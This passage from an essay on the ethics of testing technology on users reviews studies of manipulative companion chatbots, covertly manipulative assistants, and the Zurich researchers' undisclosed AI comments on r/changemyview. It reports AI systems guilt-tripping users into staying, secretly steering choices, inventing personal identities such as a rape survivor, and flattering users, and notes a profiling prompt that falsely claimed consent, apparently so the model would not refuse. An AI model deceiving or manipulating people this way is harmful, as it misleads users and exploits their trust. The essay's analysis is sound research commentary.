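| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

The researchers describe this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. That is roughly right for the number of messages, where the ratio is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent hardly any. Time spent rose by at most about sixfold, or 82 extra seconds. Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. In a sample of 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were going, and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot, Jessie, after it said it feared being left alone again.

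Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longest after the hint of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt seemed to explain any of the increases. Participants reported their feelings only after the conversation had ended, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the replies, which comes from random assignment. But a second experiment with 1,160 people supported the finding about enjoyment. Those who heard the hint were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

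In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would feel about the app. They rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The reply about grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint of "one more thing" had no significant effect on either. A company that A/B tested these replies and kept the one that produced the most messages would pick the hint, and a survey of its users might not reveal any problem.

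The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye to a companion they didn't know, as the study required. A real user may have a stronger reason to leave, such as needing sleep, but may also care more about the companion's feelings. 82 seconds is a small harm if it happens once, but the experiments can't show whether such replies bring people back the next day, or how they affect someone who gets them every night for a year.

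### Whether people notice a manipulative assistant

A flattering or clingy chatbot wastes people's time, but a chatbot might also talk them into bad decisions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Participants read about a situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated all four options before and after discussing them with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some assistants had instructions to help. Others had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and some of these also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

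In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative assistant and in 13% after talking to a helpful one. In the financial situations, the figure was about 60% for the manipulative assistants. For the helpful assistant, the paper reports 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. People switched about as often when the manipulative assistant had only a hidden goal as when it also had a list of tactics.

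Most participants still thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. In the emotional situations, 86% found the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics helpful, compared with 87% for the honest assistant. Harmful switches were more than three times as common with the manipulative one, yet a company that relied on users' ratings could hardly have told the two apart. This is the best evidence that user approval is a poor safeguard against manipulation as well as a possible cause of it.

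The study shows what an assistant can do when instructed to manipulate people, but it doesn't show what assistants do after training on user approval. The choices were hypothetical, and people might have been more careful with their own money. The researchers had good reason to avoid putting anyone at real risk. They screened out people with health problems that might make them vulnerable, had approval from an ethics board, and told everyone afterwards what the study had really been about and which options were best.

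### Two weeks without an assistant

None of these experiments shows whether using a chatbot over a longer period makes people's lives better or worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for messages sent from other devices. An ethics board approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent.

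Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that abstained for two weeks. This is a small effect, enough to make the average person in that group less lonely than about 54% of the other group. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported P-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People who abstained for longer also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But the researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotions or wider psychological well-being, so the results don't suggest that ChatGPT was making its users miserable.

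Flattery probably wasn't the main reason for the result. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Zhao and colleagues think that assistants take the place of small exchanges between people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Some participants did describe asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. If Zhao and colleagues are right, even an honest assistant could make people a little lonelier by being useful.

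Everyone in the study knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks could earn $80 for it, compared with less than $6 for the others. Also, 26% of the one-day group didn't finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers. People who would give up AI for $40 a week may depend on it less than those who refused.

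Evidence on companion apps is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and lonely people may seek out companions in the first place, so the study can't show that the app caused the lower well-being.

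To isolate the effect of a chatbot's manner, researchers have to assign people to different versions and follow them long enough for any effect to appear. OpenAI and MIT did something like this in a month-long trial with 981 people, which compared voice and text conversations, among other things. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The same paper describes an experiment on sycophancy in which an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships but more trusting of the AI, which a company measuring only trust would have counted as an improvement.

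## AI persuasion on Reddit without consent, and hidden persuasion of volunteers

OpenAI tried out its flattering update on its own customers, but researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on users of the discussion site Reddit, who hadn't chosen to talk to a chatbot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. The researchers wanted to know how often AI could earn a delta, and they told nobody on the forum about the experiment until it was over.

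### Sixteen drafts for each comment

The researchers describe their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each one to a condition:

- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: the models also saw guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had made these guesses from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
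- Community-aligned: the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post the system wrote 16 drafts, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
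|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but these rates leave out more than half of the experiment. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. Discarding them wouldn't distort the rates if they disappeared for reasons unrelated to the AI's comment. But people have more reason to delete a discussion that annoyed them than one in which they thanked a stranger for a good argument, so the remaining posts may be the ones where the AI did well.

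As a worst case, suppose that none of the missing posts earned a delta. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas (14.6% of 478), and its overall success rate falls to

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

That is still more than twice the human rate, so the missing posts probably exaggerate the AI's advantage but don't explain it away.

The comparison with people has other faults. The researchers randomised posts between versions of the AI, not between AI and human commenters, and the human average includes members who wrote a hurried sentence. They partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with individual members, which is more convincing. The generic version did better than about 96% of "experts", who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year and had earned at least 30 deltas before that. Still, a delta only shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change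 of view, which may have been small and may not have lasted a week.

Personalisation, based on profiles the researchers built from people's posting histories, made no detectable difference to persuasion. The personalised version did better than the generic one by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each condition, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points.

### Invented lives

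The forum's moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They listed some of the people the accounts had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment written as if by someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter.

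Such inventions were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 of the accounts. This is more than the extended abstract reports, perhaps because the abstract was written while the experiment was still running. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity in the first person, such as a job, an ethnic background or an experience. Only 4% claimed formal credentials. The exact shares are uncertain because Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments, but a chatbot's claim to have worked in a shelter is false however the comment was classified.

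The extended abstract mentions no instruction to invent people, but the system may have done so without one. If moving personal stories make comments more persuasive, a tournament that keeps the most persuasive of 16 drafts will tend to keep drafts with such stories. OpenAI's A/B test had similarly favoured a flattering version of ChatGPT.

Readers can't check a stranger's account of being raped the way they can look up a claim about hospital waiting times, and most people would think it cruel to ask for proof. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, counts influence that works by deceiving people as manipulation. On this view, many of the comments were manipulative, even where the argument around the story was sound. OkCupid had shown its users a false number, whereas the Reddit accounts gave people false testimony about subjects such as rape and racism,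 on which personal experience carries particular weight.

### Whether asking would have spoiled the experiment

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and apologised, but defended the study. They thought it crucial for society to know how persuasive AI is outside a laboratory, where participants know they are being watched. They argued that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a human had checked every comment. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

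It matters that people who post on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments, whereas Facebook's users had not asked anyone to change the mood of their feeds. But under the forum's rules, members could expect those counterarguments to come from people. The human check is less reassuring. The researchers seem to have looked for harmful opinions but not for harmful lies, since they let through the comment by the supposed rape survivor.

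The defence of the profiling is weaker still. The researchers said they had used only broad characteristics and had protected people's privacy with a two-step process. The Decoder points out that the instructions they had registered in advance told the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The profiling model's instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Presumably the researchers wrote this so that the model wouldn't refuse, which suggests they knew what would normally make such profiling acceptable.

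Their more serious argument for secrecy was that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Research on whether warnings weaken AI persuasion gives mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of 6 points, which would be more than a third of the total effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people on political topics, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

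Labelling every comment might well have changed the result, but researchers can get consent without doing that. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants did a persuasion task with either another participant or OpenAI's model o3, and learned only at the debriefing whether their partner was human. An ethics board had approved this. The Zurich team could have asked for volunteers on the forum who would accept that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. Volunteers would have been warier than other members, and fewer, but they would have been real posters defending their own opinions.

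That plan needed the moderators' agreement, and they say they would have refused. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* responded that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The same reader suggested that the researchers start their own forum that allowed AI. Few people might have joined, which would show how much the experiment depended on a community that others had built.

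The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Testing on old posts lets researchers compare AI arguments with human ones without deceiving anyone, but it doesn't replace a live experiment because it can't show how the original posters would have reacted.

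### An approval that settled little

Unlike the team behind Facebook's emotion experiment, the Zurich researchers went to an ethics committee beforehand, and they wrote in their abstract that it approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers informed no participants in advance and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

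According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers also changed the experiment after the review. The committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without consulting it again. They had mentioned a provision that lets a group apply for approval before it has fully defined each study. A committee that reviews a loose plan and can only give advice is much weaker than an American institutional review board.

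The moderators complained to the university in March, after the researchers told them about the experiment. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future studies. But it thought the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing publication would therefore be disproportionate. The moderators replied that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same.

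After the moderators went public, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. By then, the moderators had left the AI's comments online so that members could read them. Copies of the abstract were also circulating, so the headline figures became widely known without the full paper others needed to check them.

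Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that deceiving an online community is low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab was more concerned about the forum itself, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop arguing in good faith. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' right to study technology companies, also condemned the study.

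Individual consent can't fully answer Gilbert's objection. Even if every poster had agreed, other members would have read the invented stories and perhaps replied to them. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines include community consultation and a ban on impersonating people in such forums. Consultation is difficult because moderators don't necessarily speak for four million members. But they know the rules under which those members joined, and an ethics committee could require the moderators' agreement without polling everyone.

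### AI against trained debaters

Researchers can learn a good deal about AI persuasion from volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win £1,000. The AI out-persuaded them, and 43 of them came back for the second experiment after training with it.

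The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, the unrestricted AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

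This is much better evidence than the Reddit study of how AI and people compare, because the researchers assigned participants to human or AI persuaders at random and measured their opinions before and after. It also weakens the claim that society had to rely on unwitting forum members to find out how persuasive AI is. It can't show whether covert bots could operate in a real community without anyone noticing. The Reddit study offers some evidence on this, because the Zurich researchers reported that no member ever suspected their comments of being AI-written. However, Reddit had removed many of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators told members about them.

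Hackenburg and colleagues also studied people in conversations that were plainly about the policy. In ordinary life, someone using a chatbot to change people's politics would first have to get them to talk to it about politics. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and governments can use the same models.

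### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 that randomly assigned 3,160 recruited participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

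Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. If the groups were of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them has a standard error of about 0.044, so the true effect of hidden persuasion could be zero or as large as 0.12, which is a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would make the estimate more precise.

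Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. This seems right for political opinions that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. It fits r/changemyview less well, because members went there to have their views challenged. The accounts on r/changemyview hid who was arguing, but not the aim of changing the poster's mind. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot, but didn't know what it was arguing for.

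Hidden persuasion can also work well when the subject is bound to come up. A shopper, for example, mentions products from the start, so a chatbot doesn't have to wait to promote one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help, and some of the chatbots secretly promoted sponsored titles. When the chatbot could use any tactic, 61% of people picked a sponsored book, far more than when the sponsored books merely appeared among the options. Only 18% of them detected the bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% detected it.

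### Whether consent covers a hidden aim

Kalla's participants can't have agreed to everything the researchers did, because a consent form that described the hidden persuasion would have revealed it. Their consent still has some value, and a study like this may meet the Belmont commission's conditions for incomplete disclosure. Unlike OkCupid's test, the study clearly needed concealment, because researchers can't measure how well hidden persuasion works if they tell participants about it.

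Some researchers tell participants that they are withholding details. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study in which a chatbot had a concealed incentive to steer people, stated that "we will not describe all study details up front" and promised an explanation at the end. It also mentioned mildly persuasive language as a risk. People who objected could decline, and those who agreed had some idea of what might happen. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), by contrast, researchers told 24 volunteers halfway through that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, so the same people provided data before and after they knew.

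A general warning probably covers a hidden aim if the aim involves the kind of risk the form described. Someone who agrees to discuss a fictional scenario for half an hour with a chatbot that may be persuasive has little to complain about when the researchers reveal its hidden aim. Eight weeks of ordinary use is different, because people bring their own problems to the chatbot. Suppose the policy was rent control, and a tenant asked whether she could afford to move. She would expect help with her budget, and a form that mentioned only "testing a new chatbot" would not have prepared her for politically slanted advice. A form warning that the chatbot might express opinions, and that the researchers would not explain all its instructions until the end, would have prepared her much better.

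The abstract of Kalla's study doesn't describe the wording of the consent form or the debriefing, and the ethics of the experiment depend heavily on both. The experiment's length also matters under American rules. Yale's ethics committee had exempted the short, open conversations in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found AI models more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But the Common Rule's exemption for brief behavioural studies would hardly cover an eight-week experiment.

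The small effect doesn't excuse the concealment, because Kalla could not have known beforehand that it would be small, and earlier studies gave good reason to expect a larger one. A few people may also have been affected much more than the average. If the policy came up for only one participant in ten, and those participants moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would still be 0.034. To rule this out, researchers would have to look separately at the people who discussed the policy most.

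The design limited one kind of harm, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. Supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions, which would have left little net effect on opinion. A company or government that used the same method would push everyone the same way. Among 100 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point is a million people, enough to decide a close election. This risk makes it more valuable to research how large the effect is, but it also means that a small average effect would not excuse a company that did this to its customers.

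### What a debriefing can repair

Some effects of AI persuasion last long enough for debriefing to matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), whose participants all gave informed consent, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Correcting participants afterwards can undo at least some of the damage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Chatbots that argued for a theory increased belief in it, and people trusted AI more after talking to these chatbots than to ones that argued against a theory. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Conspiracy theories are easier to correct than political arguments, because a researcher can point to what was false. A political argument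 may be one-sided without containing any false statements, so researchers would need to tell participants which view the chatbot had pushed and show them the best arguments for the other side.

Researchers who recruit participants can contact all of them at the end and let anyone who objects withdraw their data. The Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators instead of the posters, and members heard about the experiment from the moderators more than a month later. The researchers could have sent each poster a private message identifying the AI's comment and correcting any invented story. Someone who gave a delta to the supposed rape survivor and then left the forum may still believe he exists.

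## Criteria for telling a product test from a psychological experiment

The Zurich researchers did not claim to be improving Reddit, but most company tests are harder to classify. James Grimmelmann, on The Laboratorium, describes an experiment as changing what people experience and then observing the results, which every A/B test does. So calling a test an experiment doesn't settle whether the company needed consent or outside review. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed at least eight criteria for identifying tests that need consent or review, and the criteria often conflict.

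### The purpose of a test and who runs it

The Common Rule uses purpose as its criterion, covering only work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Meyer explains, in the handbook edited by Selinger and colleagues, how American regulators apply this criterion to hospitals. A hospital that introduces a practice and collects data to see whether it worked is only improving its own quality. If it also wants the data as scientific evidence about the practice, the same project may count as research, even though the patients get the same treatment.

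One reason to care about purpose is that people in a basic research study bear its risks, while the benefits mostly go to others later. Someone in a test of a search engine may at least get a better search engine. But a product test can also fail to benefit its users. When the casino learned that its customers didn't notice worse odds, the customers gained nothing.

Facebook's emotion experiment had two purposes, so it is hard to classify by purpose. Meyer points out that it would easily have passed as quality improvement if the researchers had written up the results a bit differently, or not at all.

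Purpose also seems to matter little to the people who might end up in a test. *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) reports a survey of 3,539 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, taken just after the emotion experiment became news. The analysis covers the 2,102 who hadn't heard of the experiment. Each person read one of ten descriptions of it. Of those who read the standard description, 24% said the researchers should not be allowed to go ahead. The share was also 24% when the description left out the plan to publish, and 25% when it left out the possible benefit to the product.

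How Facebook changed the feed mattered more. When the description said the researchers would only add positive posts and not hide any, 14% of respondents objected. Respondents weren't told that users hadn't consented, so the survey probably understates opposition to the real experiment, but comparing responses to the different descriptions is still informative.

Whether the Common Rule applies also depends on who runs or pays for a study, and PNAS relied on this when it defended publishing Facebook's results. This criterion is easy to apply if universities and companies work separately, but Puschmann and Bozdag note that large internet companies hire social scientists, publish in journals and write papers with academics. A change to a user's feed has the same effect whether or not a professor is involved, and the user can't tell which is the case.

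The DETOUR Act, an American bill, would not have made this distinction. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), it would have required online services to notify users and get their consent for any "behavioral or psychological experiment or research", including A/B tests. That would have closed the gap in the Common Rule, but it would also have treated a test of button colours like a test of emotions.

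### A/B tests and C/D experiments

Benbunan-Fich (2017), in *The ethics of online research with unsuspecting users*, proposes looking at what the company changes. On this account, a company running an A/B test shows users two versions of a page to evaluate its interface. In a "C/D" (code/deception) experiment, the company modifies its algorithm to misinform or mislead people. Pratt Institute's *Internal Review* (2019) quotes the definition of such an experiment as code "altered to induce deception with manipulated results". Benbunan-Fich worries that users haven't consented to these experiments, that the company deceives them on purpose, and that no rules protect people in privately funded behavioural research.

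The distinction is useful because it separates a few troubling tests from thousands of routine ones without requiring proof of the company's motives. OkCupid's false match scores would be a C/D experiment even if Rudder had never blogged about them. The distinction also draws attention to changes that users can't see, such as a new ranking formula.

However, it ties deception to deep changes in the system, and each often occurs without the other. OkCupid's lie was shallow, since the matching formula kept working and only the displayed number was wrong. A false "almost sold out" notice also changes only the interface. Conversely, a company can rewrite its ranking algorithm every week without telling anyone anything untrue. For the emotion experiment, Facebook did change what its algorithm selected, but that makes it a C/D experiment only if leaving out posts without saying so is deception.

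Researchers disagree about whether deception is acceptable in experiments. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) reports that economists generally forbid it, mainly because people who have been deceived once will expect deception in every later study. In practice, economists treat an outright lie as worse than an omission, and several of their field experiments have relied on omissions. Computer security researchers often have to deceive someone to find out whether an attack would work. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) accepts such deception if the study is valuable enough and bystanders would not be significantly harmed.

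A criterion based on deception will also miss tests that do harm honestly. LinkedIn, the professional network, ran some that may have.

### LinkedIn's connection suggestions

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts to members. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* reports that engineers adjusting the algorithm randomly varied how many suggestions people saw and how many of these were "weak ties", people who shared few connections with the member. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they hear about different jobs. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and Guillaume Saint-Jacques of MIT used the data to test this claim and published the results in *Science* in 2022.

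The tests took place in 2015 and 2019 and included over 20 million members. For the 2015 tests, the researchers counted a job as having come through a connection if the member joined the company at least a year after the connection did and the two had already been connected for a year. Moderately weak ties led to jobs most often. The chance of a job rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, and then fell.

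If weak ties help people find jobs, the tests probably affected some people's careers. Two of the seven versions tested in 2019, which covered about 1.8 million members, led people to form fewer weak ties. The researchers couldn't yet count the resulting jobs, but they found that members who gained weak ties applied for more jobs. Imperial College London criticises LinkedIn for subjecting 20 million workers to "thousands of experiments" without their knowledge and affecting their ability to get a job. "Thousands" seems too high for this study, which compared 13 versions, but the complaint about jobs has some merit.

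LinkedIn has a good defence of its experiment. The largest earlier studies had suggested that close ties lead to more jobs, so the company had no clear reason to think that members with fewer weak ties were getting the worse version. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise, and traditionally require it before they assign treatments at random. LinkedIn also had to suggest somebody, and its members could ignore the suggestions.

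Equipoise makes a random assignment fair, but it doesn't make the stakes low. A trial of two cancer drugs normally needs the patients' consent even if nobody knows which drug is better. A LinkedIn member who missed a job because of the tests will never find out, so LinkedIn can't put it right.

The case also shows that a test's purpose is a weak criterion. LinkedIn seems to have run these tests to improve its suggestions, and researchers later analysed them as social science. MIT's ethics board approved the study. If the board reviewed only the later analysis, it could protect members' data but not change which suggestions they had received.

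### Effects on users

After the outcry over Facebook's emotion experiment, Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, announced in *Research at Facebook* that projects on "deeply personal" content, such as emotions, would need an enhanced check. This criterion would have caught the emotion experiment but not LinkedIn's tests, which measured connections and job applications, even though missing a job is usually worse than feeling slightly gloomier for a week. The distinction between feelings and clicks hardly works for chatbots, because a thumbs-up is a click that records how an answer made someone feel.

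Kohavi and Longbotham, like Meyer, compare a test with what the company does or could do anyway. This is reasonable if the ordinary service is decent. But on some companion apps, more than half of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative, so by this standard the departure from normal would be a reply that politely let people leave, not another clingy one.

Other writers judge a test by whether users would expect it. Puschmann and Bozdag cite Mary DeRosa's view that some people would have knowingly agreed to research like Facebook's, but that probably none of them did. But many users didn't know Facebook filtered their feeds at all, so by this standard its everyday ranking would need consent too. Meyer suggests that a company can reset people's expectations before a test. That is fine if the company says plainly what it will do, but people also learn to expect bad treatment. If everyone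 assumed that dating sites lie about match scores, a false score would still be a lie even though users expected it.

Few people dispute that vulnerable people need extra protection. The Common Rule requires it, and so do the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's eight conditions for acceptable social experiments, which Puschmann and Bozdag list. But vulnerable users are hard to identify. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, testers could easily have missed the few users whom the chatbot harmed. A company could search for distressed users to exclude them from a test, but it would have to infer their mental health from their messages, and could then use that information to target them.

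Van de Poel also asks whether researchers can control an experiment and whether the subjects can stop it. This suggests a further criterion, which is whether the effects can be undone. Testing an ugly button does no lasting damage. OkCupid could correct the false scores it had shown users, but it couldn't bring about the meetings those scores had prevented. This criterion is hard to apply in advance, because a company often doesn't know which effects will last. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that couldn't undo anything people had already done on the chatbot's advice.

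### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the eight criteria to five disputed cases and to Bing's test of longer ad headlines, included as an example of an ordinary product test. A "yes" counts in favour of consent or independent review. Several answers are matters of judgement.

| Criterion | Bing headlines | Facebook emotions | OkCupid false scores | LinkedIn suggestions | GPT-4o update | Reddit persuasion |
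|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at general knowledge | No | Partly | Partly | Only afterwards | No | Yes |
| University researchers involved | No | Yes | No | In the analysis | No | Yes |
| Concerned with feelings | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Outside normal service | No | For some users | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| False statements to users | No | No | Yes | No | Some flattery | Yes |
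| Serious risk to vulnerable users | No | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Contrary to users' expectations | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Effects hard to undo | No | Probably not | For some users | Yes | For some users | Partly |

The criteria conflict most over the GPT-4o update. It was a product test with no university involved, so American research rules would not have covered it, but it may well have put vulnerable people at more risk than any other case in the table. By contrast, OkCupid lied outright to users in its test but probably did most of them little harm. Facebook's experiment looks worse than LinkedIn's if feelings matter most, but better if lasting effects matter most.

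The distinction is hard to draw partly because the criteria address different questions. Purpose and the researcher's identity help to decide whether a test counts as research, while deception and risk affect what a company owes its users, whatever it calls the test. A company's product test that changes how a chatbot replies to suicidal people therefore needs far more protection for participants than a psychologist's experiment comparing two wordings of a thank-you note.

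Combining the criteria mechanically doesn't help much. If meeting one criterion were enough to require review, companies would have to submit any test that measured feelings, even a harmless survey about a new font. If a test had to meet all eight, none of these cases would clearly qualify.

### Review inside companies

Schroepfer conceded that Facebook should have considered ways of studying emotions without an experiment, and that more senior people should have reviewed the plan. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the system that followed. An employee proposes a project to a research lead trained in ethics, who can quickly approve a project such as changing a button's size. The lead sends projects about particular groups or deeply personal topics to five experts with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. The research begins only if all five agree that the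 benefits are clear and that the possible harms have been dealt with.

This improved on 2012, but it depended on the lead recognising a problem, and a test of connection suggestions would probably look like a routine product improvement. Schroepfer's rules also required further review for work with academics, but in LinkedIn's case that review might have come after members had seen the suggestions.

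Facebook's five experts were employees. Meyer notes in the handbook edited by Selinger and colleagues that company boards almost always only advise management, which makes the final decision. Meyer recommends including outside ethicists and ordinary users, because insiders can forget what outsiders don't know. Some of Facebook's staff, for example, may never have realised that people thought their feeds were unfiltered. But studies of university boards have found that lay members don't always feel able to speak up unless there are several of them.

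Since about 2007, a council of Google engineers has checked proposed experiments against a list of good practices, mainly to make sure they are well designed. The genetic testing company 23andMe has sent most of its research to an outside ethics board since about 2009, and Microsoft and Fitbit have sent some of theirs. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes a review system that Microsoft Research built for people who study the web. Meyer wrote in 2018 that very little was known about such processes, including how common they were. Outsiders can't judge how strict these boards are without figures on how many tests they reject or change.

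Tests that nobody labels as research may get less attention. TechRound, citing documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR, reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and integrity reviews of product changes. A team would fill in a form and get an instant decision from an AI model. These reviews are separate from Facebook's research panel, but they might be the only check on a risky product test that never reached the panel.

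### Consent, opt-outs and debriefing

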